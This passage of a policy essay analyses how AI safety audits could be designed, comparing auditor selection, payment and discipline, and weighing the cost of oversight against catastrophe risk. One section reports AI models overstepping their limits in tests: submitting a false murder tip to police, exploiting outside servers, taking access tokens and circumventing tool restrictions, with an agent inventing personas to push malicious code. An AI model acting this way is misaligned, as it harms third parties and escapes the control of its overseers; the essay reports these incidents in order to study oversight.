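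The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. These plants had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimated drop in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

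The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the pay or the repeat readings. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this evidence is weaker because the bonus scheme started for every auditor in the new system at the same time.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old system had many of the usual safeguards for auditors, and they failed. Laws that rely on similar safeguards may fail too, and the risk is greater for laws that have fewer.

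A low price would be a warning sign in AI auditing too. In the earlier example, eight reviewers working for ten weeks cost about $1.3 million. If a firm offered to do the same job for $100,000, someone should ask which parts it planned to skip.

The repeat readings would be harder to adapt to AI audits. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods, so a large gap between their readings and the auditor's usually meant the auditor was wrong. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and honest experts can disagree about that. Repeat checks would work better for factual questions, such as whether the developer ran a promised test before release or how many transcripts the auditor read.

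A lottery also requires a good supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them volunteered than the researchers could use. OpenAI named four assessors in November, and they do different kinds of work. An audit would be independent but not very useful if a lottery assigned Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, to check a company's incident reports.

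Honest reports changed behavior in Gujarat because the regulator could penalize the plants heavily. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. A $1 million fine is a much weaker threat to a frontier developer, so honest audits might change its conduct less, unless customers or investors reacted to them.

Leniency would probably also take a different form than in Gujarat, where auditors made up numbers. An AI developer doesn't need auditors to lie if it can limit what they investigate. OpenAI, for example, let outsiders investigate what its agents had done but not how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor chosen by lottery would have written much the same report under those limits, so taking the choice of auditor away from the developer helps the public less if the developer still controls access.

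### Who picks, pays, reads and disciplines

The table compares arrangements that exist with several that people have proposed or could borrow from other industries.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the full report | Who can discipline the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews so far | Developer, by invitation | Mostly donors | Developer and METR | Nobody |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developer's board committee | Nobody |
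| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer | No designated body |
| Licensed private regulators | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | The private regulator, which reports to government | Government, through the license |
| Opt-in private governance | Developer, if it takes part | Developer | The certifying body | Government, through accreditation |
| Industry standards body | The body | Member companies | The body and the agency above it | The agency above it |
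| Public overseer, as in accounting | Company's independent directors | Company | Company and overseer | Overseer |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, by lottery | Central pool | Plant and regulator | Regulator |

**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee read the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

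The accord contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. Trump called it "morally binding", but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that he also described the approach as "self-policing", which is more accurate. The National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what counts as independence, how auditors should test the controls, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

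At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

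The board committee is the most promising part. Since 2002, American listed companies have had to let independent directors, rather than managers, hire the auditor. The AI companies could adopt the same rule at almost no cost. But directors still answer to shareholders, who may prefer an early release to a thorough audit.

The government may add its own oversight. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the federal AI task force, suggested that auditors could report to boards, with officials still able to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

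### Illinois requires an audit and New York doesn't

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. This last requirement came after the state senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

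The act requires the developer to give the auditor everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its public documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read the material on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The act also requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the audit covers that too, but an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework.

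The independence rules don't stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a bad report or keeping a friendly one forever. The act also doesn't define a financial interest, so it isn't clear whether the term covers consulting contracts or the free computing that METR receives from developers. PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, became the first reseller of OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT in 2024, so it might not qualify to audit OpenAI.

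State officials will also know less than the auditor. Once the auditor delivers the report, the developer has 30 days to make a summary and a redacted version public. It must also send the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask to see the report, the developer may still redact trade secrets and other sensitive details.

The act has no system for licensing or disqualifying auditors. Its fines and its ban on misleading statements apply to developers. An auditor that wrote a false report could face liability under general fraud and negligence laws and damage to its reputation, but it would not answer to an Illinois regulator of auditors. In this respect the act is weaker than the old system in Gujarat.

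New York's law requires no audit, though reports about it conflict. The New York State Senate's replacement text requires a developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks. With each new model, the developer must also publish how much outside evaluators took part, and it could probably comply by reporting that none did. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law".

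The confusion probably comes from other versions of the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the bill as introduced required third-party auditors, but the final law didn't. A new bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, would require a yearly outside safety audit and set fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

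New York has a checker that developers neither choose nor hire. The state has opened a research center at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems and help officials review developers' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports initial backing of $55 million in donations and capital. But the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026). Illinois's auditors will be able to see much more, but the developers will hire them.

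### Why not use government inspectors?

Private checkers have some advantages over government agencies. They can change a test within a week, while an agency may need months to change a rule. They can also pay their staff more. At $400 an hour, a full-time reviewer brings in about $800,000 a year, which leaves room for a salary well above the roughly $200,000 limit on the main American civil service pay scale.

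Support for outside audits also crosses party lines. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) reports that in May 2026, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to President Biden, urged Congress to require third-party audits of developers' safety claims. Buchanan also advises Anthropic.

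In Gujarat, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one, because the plants wanted favorable reports and accuracy made those harder to get. This is evidence against advocates' expectation that competition will make private auditors better. Developers that sincerely want to find their own weaknesses will pay for good auditors, but they are also the developers that need audits least.

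Capture is a risk for any auditor, since private auditors' staff and government inspectors may both hope to work for the developer. Government inspectors don't lose their funding when one company dislikes a report, but their political superiors can stop them from publishing it.

The shortage of qualified people is a weaker objection to a basic compliance audit than to permanent inspection. Putting eight reviewers at each of six developers for ten weeks a year takes 480 person-weeks, or about ten people working full-time. Finding ten people is feasible, even if conflicts of interest keep some of them off particular companies. Ten people couldn't provide the continuous, company-wide checks that Brundage and colleagues want at the higher assurance levels.

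### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed regulatory markets, in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for customers and decide how to achieve the outcomes. The government supervises the regulators and holds them to the safety standards.

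The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed organizations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already passed a smaller pilot version that lets the state approve up to five such organizations.

In the simple model, an audit firm with one client had no financial reason to be honest. Licensing may give it one if a firm caught being dishonest loses its license and the other work the license would have brought in. The government could also refuse licenses to firms that sell consulting to developers.

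The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would still typically select and pay the organization that certifies them. If five licensed regulators compete, a developer can choose the most lenient, which gives the other four a reason to relax their standards. Supporters can reply that the government would withdraw the license of any regulator that failed to deliver the required safety, but when disasters are rare, the government would take a very long time to detect that failure. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% and a lenient one lets it rise to 1%. Over ten years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one 90%. The government would therefore have to judge regulators on near misses and on its own tests of their work, which again requires officials who understand the technology.

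A better reply is to stop developers from choosing their regulator. The government could license several regulators and assign one to each developer for a few years at a fixed fee. That would keep the private sector's pay and speed but give up most of the competition for customers, which Hadfield's scheme depends on for innovation. Regulators could still compete on quality for their next license. The institute itself prefers compulsory insurance.

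### Audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball favors a version called private governance, in which developers can choose whether to take part. A non-profit named Fathom has turned it into model legislation. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected a developer from some lawsuits if it met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. The bill failed this session. In Connecticut's pilot, certification will help a company in court but won't fully shield it.

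Voluntary participation makes such a law easier to pass, and it gives careful developers a reward that an ordinary audit doesn't. It also gives every developer a strong reason to look for a certificate that is easy to get. For the company with $50 billion in assets in the earlier example, complete protection from lawsuits would be worth up to $50 million a year, about 30 times the cost of a $1.7 million review.

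The people harmed would bear that cost. They face an expected loss of $500 million a year and could hope to recover $50 million of it in court. If certification takes away their right to sue, it has to cut the expected loss by at least a tenth to leave them no worse off. A good certifier might cut it by much more, but a lenient one could leave victims without compensation and with models no safer than before.

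A state could reduce the temptation by canceling the protection for every developer that a lax body had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid lax bodies, if they expected the state to act before a disaster.

### A regulator owned by the industry

American stockbrokers have their own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It is a private non-profit that inspects more than 3,000 firms and can fine or expel them. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and members' fees provide most of its income, which exceeds $1 billion a year. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

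An AI standards body on this model would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, because they would have no other body to go to. It could pay specialists well and send them wherever it chose. The White House accord is a very small step toward such a body, since its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They didn't agree to let a joint body inspect them, and a developer could leave such a body if no law backed it.

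A small membership is the bigger problem. FINRA has so many members that few can threaten its budget, whereas a body with six members paying equal fees would get a sixth of its money from each. The largest developers might also write standards that suited them and burdened newcomers. Congress could respond by making membership compulsory, setting the fees by law and requiring a majority of directors from outside the industry. Even then, the body could miss serious misconduct. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, although he ran it through a part of the business outside their authority. The SEC also missed it, despite several tips.

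### An overseer for the auditors

After Enron, Congress still let companies pay their own auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors. The board decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects those firms' audits and fines them for poor work. A levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the board, which cost about $400 million in 2025. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress didn't adopt that.

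The board's inspectors still reported significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023. They choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But financial auditing still needs someone to check it, even with a long history and detailed standards that AI auditing lacks.

An overseer could recheck AI audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. With only half a dozen large developers, each audited once a year, it could repeat part of every audit. It could also require auditors to disclose what a developer had refused to show them. The American center that tests AI models is an obvious candidate, but Congress would have to give it the power to see auditors' files and publish its findings.

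### Who bears the cost

At the rates given earlier for an outside review, auditing six developers would cost $7.7 million in auditors' fees and $2.4 million in the developers' staff time each year. The table shows who would pay under different designs. It assumes that repeating a fifth of the work adds a fifth to the fees, and that a public overseer employs ten people at $800,000 each, which is the British institute's total cost per employee.

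| Design | Developers | Taxpayers | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors pay the auditors | $2.4 million | – | $7.7 million |
| Developers hire the auditors | $10.1 million | – | – |
| Government assigns auditors, repeats a fifth of the work and pays from taxes | $2.4 million | $9.2 million | – |
| The same, with a levy on developers | $11.6 million | – | – |
| Developers hire the auditors, and a levy pays for an overseer | $18.1 million | – | – |

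The accord and the Illinois law both follow the second row, and Illinois also charges developers the cost of administering its law. Licensed private regulators would cost developers about the same, plus whatever the government charged them for licensing. An industry standards body would be closest to the levy with assigned auditors, although its members would also pay for writing the rules.

With a levy, developers can pay for audits without choosing the auditors. Assigning auditors and repeating a fifth of their work would cost the six companies together about $1.5 million a year more than hiring their own. An overseer would cost them about $8 million more, roughly Anthropic's hourly revenue.

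## How much risk is left, and how much oversight would it justify?

Nobody knows how much risk remains under today's oversight. The harm seen so far is small, and estimates of the yearly chance of a catastrophe differ by a factor of about 50. Under mid-range assumptions, the roughly $100 million a year that outsiders spend on monitoring would pay for itself if it removed 1% of the risk, but nobody has measured whether it does.

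### What oversight missed

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In a routine test, Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page had a tip form. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect.

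The tip went to spam and no detective saw it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in October. They called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) quotes a Federal Trade Commission spokesman as saying immediate disclosure was "not optional", but a company can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed. California's 15-day reporting deadline wouldn't have helped even if it had covered this case, because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident.

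The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four types.

| What Claude did | Example |
|---|---|
| Ran commands on an outside server | Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's public analysis tool and used it to finish a calculation |
| Submitted a real form | An unreleased model sent a form to a government website after losing its practice copy |
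| Got around a fee or access token | Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and queried the server directly |
| Got around limits on its own tools | Several models used link shorteners to fetch addresses that were too long |

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, and the police account of the tip is consistent with that. Such cases are hard to find, which is more worrying. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the search missed. Staff came across it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing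 else as serious. It published that result on 9 September, almost three weeks before it found the police tip.

The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard the company looks for them. In this case, outside review helped before METR had read anything.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post by a security specialist, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic then revised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

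Overseers have had accidents too. Digital Trends reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet across 122 runs of its tests. In the most serious, an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real software project. More testing like this would bring more accidents unless the institute isolated its tests better.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from Anthropic, also describes a new classifier that detects a model's attempt to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

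### Why a clean record proves little

Some of the remaining harm is easy to estimate. A law professor points out in PhillyVoice that if agents carry out a million tasks a day and make a serious mistake once in 10,000, they make 100 such mistakes a day. If each mistake costs $1,000, the total is $36.5 million a year.

The chance of a catastrophe can't be estimated by counting past cases, because there have been none in about four years of widespread chatbot use. Four years without one would be 96% likely if the true chance were 1% a year and 99.96% likely if it were 1 in 10,000, so the record is barely evidence for one figure over the other. With 95% confidence, it rules out only yearly chances above 53%, and even that assumes that the models of 2022 were as dangerous as today's.

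Insurers often estimate rare large losses from frequent small ones. Suppose 100 AI incidents a year each cost at least $10,000. If the number of incidents falls tenfold each time the loss threshold rises tenfold, the chance of a loss of at least $1 trillion is one in a million per year. If the number falls tenfold only when the threshold rises a hundredfold, the chance is 1%. Telling these patterns apart would require data on many large losses.

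The large harms may also have different causes from the small ones. A model that submits the wrong form has little in common with a model that helps a terrorist grow a virus, so a count of the first doesn't predict the second. The incidents are better evidence about control, because they show that models sometimes work around restrictions and that the developer may take months to notice.

### How developers describe the remaining risk

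Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. One concern is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models are severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone having noticed. If they were, it thinks catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

These phrases are hard to use in a calculation. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for chances of 5% to 20%. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the two claims together would imply a 2% to 8% chance of unmitigated harm. Anthropic presumably means a much lower chance, because it rates the overall risk from misalignment as low. If "very unlikely" means 0.1%, the chance of unmitigated harm would be 0.04%.

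The American nuclear regulator's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is a chance below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets it because they have decades of failure data on pumps and valves, but there is no comparable data on an AI model's aims.

Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between February and August. It also said it was less confident about Model 2, an unreleased model, because the company's most concrete tests no longer register improvements in what the models can do, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

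METR has tended to agree with Anthropic's conclusions but to object to its reasoning. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several parts of the argument weak. It also acknowledged that its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is decent evidence against frequent harm but poor evidence about a rare catastrophe.

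The disagreement was sharper over February's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. METR accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

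The later reviews followed a similar pattern. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarized METR's response as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. In November, METR added that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted on automated research could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

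The outside reviewers mostly confirm the rating, but they can't supply the missing number. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report as well, and Mowshowitz criticized it in *Anthropic Risk Report* for not doing so.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The best-known estimates of the risk come from surveys and forecasting tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

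The last column of the table converts the answers to a constant yearly chance so that they can be compared. For estimates with no date, it uses an arbitrary period of 20 years.

| Who | Estimate | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| Specialists in the same tournament | 12% | 0.16% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median), 14% (mean) | 0.26% (median) |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | 0.5–1.4% |

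These people weren't all asked about the same event, and nobody has a track record of predicting the end of civilization. The tournament's participants argued with each other for months and still hardly changed their minds, so the gap isn't just due to some not having heard the others' arguments. Amodei runs a company that sells the technology and presents itself as the careful one, so his interests could bias his estimate in either direction. Both surveys also predate the events of 2026.

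### When oversight pays for itself

Suppose a program of oversight costs C a year. Without it, there is a yearly chance p of a catastrophe that would cost H. If the program removes a share r of that risk, it pays for itself when

r × p × H > C

If the yearly chance of $1 trillion in harm is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, so a program that costs $1 billion a year would have to remove more than 10% of the risk to justify its cost. The next table gives the share it would have to remove under other assumptions, at the same cost.

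| Yearly chance | Harm: $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | Can't pay | Can't pay | 33% | 3.3% |
| 0.3% | Can't pay | 33% | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

A tenfold change in either p or H changes the answer tenfold, but H is much more uncertain. The estimates of p above run from 0.03% to 1.4%. H might be $500 billion, as in the earlier examples. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and each life counted for $1 million, H would be $800 trillion, which is 1,600 times as much. (American regulators value a life at about $10 million, but most of the world is poorer.)

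Combining a low probability from one source with a moderate harm from another can understate the expected loss, because the two may describe different events. The superforecasters' 0.03% was for an event that kills a tenth of humanity. Multiplying it by $800 trillion gives an expected loss of about $220 billion a year, so a $1 billion program would have to remove only 0.5% of the risk to break even. Even the lowest estimate in the table therefore supports a good deal of oversight, provided that the oversight works at all.

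Oversight that delays new models has a second cost, because people get the benefits later. If D is the value of what they miss, the program pays for itself when r × p × H exceeds C + D. Suppose each year's new models bring the public $300 billion a year in benefits. A month's delay then costs $25 billion. In the original case, the expected loss was only $10 billion, so no program that caused a month's delay every year could pay for itself. If the harm were $10 trillion, such a program would have to remove 26% of the risk to break even.

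Waiting looks better when the harm can't be undone, as with the release of a virus or the theft of model weights. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and a month of testing would settle the question at a cost of $25 billion. If a dangerous model would do $1 trillion of damage, releasing it now carries an expected loss of $100 billion, so the test is worth its cost. But if the developer could withdraw the model and repair the damage for $100 billion, the expected loss would be only $10 billion, less than the cost of the test, and it would be better to release the model and watch it closely.

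### Charles Jones's answer

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to work out how much a country should spend on the worst AI risks. According to Gilson (2026), he considers the risk that someone uses AI to make something like a supervirus and the risk that a superintelligent AI wipes people out by itself, perhaps without malice.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. Under this approach, people should keep spending until the last dollar no longer buys enough safety. At $10 million a life, another $100 per person is worth spending if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by more than 1 in 100,000.

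The 5% is the value of removing the whole risk. If the money could remove only a fifth of the risk, it would be worth spending at most about 1% of GDP. Jones therefore built a model in which the best level of spending also depends on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he tried, the best level was at least 1% of GDP a year, even if people cared nothing about future generations.

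The investment writer Klement summarizes how the result changes with the assumptions. In the starting case, it is roughly 15% of GDP, about four times what the United States spends on defense.

| Change to the starting case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | Roughly 15% |
| The risk is half as large | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove a fifth of the risk, instead of half | 5.9% |
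| People also value future generations | 29.5% |

The result is nearly proportional to both the size of the risk and the share of it that spending can remove. Jones had to assume that share because there are no data on it.

He also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the AI risk over the next decade is at least as large. The comparison shows how much loss a frightened country will accept, but doesn't prove that the response was worth it. It is also imperfect because people could see the virus spreading and knew that staying at home reduced their risk.

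One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion, some 3,000 times what the main outside monitors spend. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), concludes from Jones's paper that spending should be more than 1,000 times higher. But monitoring couldn't absorb anything close to $300 billion, which would pay for 375,000 people at the British institute's cost of $800,000 per employee. Most of the money would have to go to other things, such as safety research or defenses against epidemics. Jones himself says he can't say exactly what the right number is.

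In earlier work, Jones asked how much risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. They might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for decades of 10% growth if extra income loses its value slowly as they get richer, but would accept only about a 4% chance if it loses its value faster. *The AI Dilemma*, an extension and summary of that model for non-economists, adds the possibility that the economy grows without advanced AI. This weakens the case for taking large risks, because people who wait still get richer.

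### Nobody has measured what oversight removes

No one has measured r for a safety framework, an AI audit or an embedded assessment, and an ordinary trial would take too long. Suppose each developer had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and audits halved it. A trial would need about 9,300 company-years to detect the difference reliably, which would take more than 1,500 years with six developers.

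We can break r into parts and guess at each. Suppose 30% of the risk lies in areas that an audit covers, the auditor finds 60% of the serious problems there, and the developer fixes half of those in time. The audit then removes 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%, of the risk. Even this fairly good audit falls just short of the 10% that the original example required.

Researchers could measure the second of these parts by planting known violations in a company's logs and counting how many the auditor catches, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. They could also record how long a developer takes to fix what the auditor reports. The share of the risk that an audit covers would remain a judgment, because nobody knows where the next serious failure will come from.

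The effect could also be negative. If a clean audit leads a developer to release its next model with fewer checks, the extra risk may cancel out the 9%. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program likewise had mixed results.

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches. In his explanation for resigning, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies weren't being careful enough and that people should look beyond specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. If he is right, a better-funded auditor could confirm that a company follows every written rule and still miss most of the danger.

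### Is there too little oversight, or would more be a waste?

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. They argue that democratic governments should not be guided by the value of all future generations, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. The break-even rule supports their case for more spending, at least for cheap forms of oversight. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% and the harm is $1 trillion, the present $103 million breaks even by removing 1% of the risk. With the superforecasters' probability and the harm they had in mind, removing 0.05% is enough.

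These figures are for the whole budget, and the next $100 million might achieve less than the first. But a lot of obvious work remains. No outside group has published a review from inside Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI like the one METR did at Anthropic. A search that takes 72 days to find a false police report could also be made faster without delaying any model.

The case against more oversight is strongest when everyone's costs are included. If six developers each spent $570 million a year on running safeguards, the estimate for Anthropic, the total with outside monitoring would be about $3.5 billion. With a 0.03% yearly chance of $1 trillion in harm, the expected loss is only $300 million a year, so even perfect protection wouldn't be worth the price. Someone who expects AI accidents to be expensive but limited, and most of them reversible, could reasonably think the industry already spends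 enough.

The harm from delay strengthens this case. About five million people die every month. If future AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, getting it a month late would mean 50,000 more deaths, a loss of $50 billion if each life is valued at $1 million. The 1% figure is an optimistic guess about medicine, but the probabilities on the other side of the argument are guesses too.

The two sides could agree on p and H and still disagree about r, the share of the risk that oversight removes. With the superforecasters' expected loss of $220 billion a year, a $1 billion program that delays nothing breaks even if it removes 0.5% of the risk. If it also delays each year's new models by a month, which costs $25 billion by the earlier estimate, it has to remove about 12% to break even.
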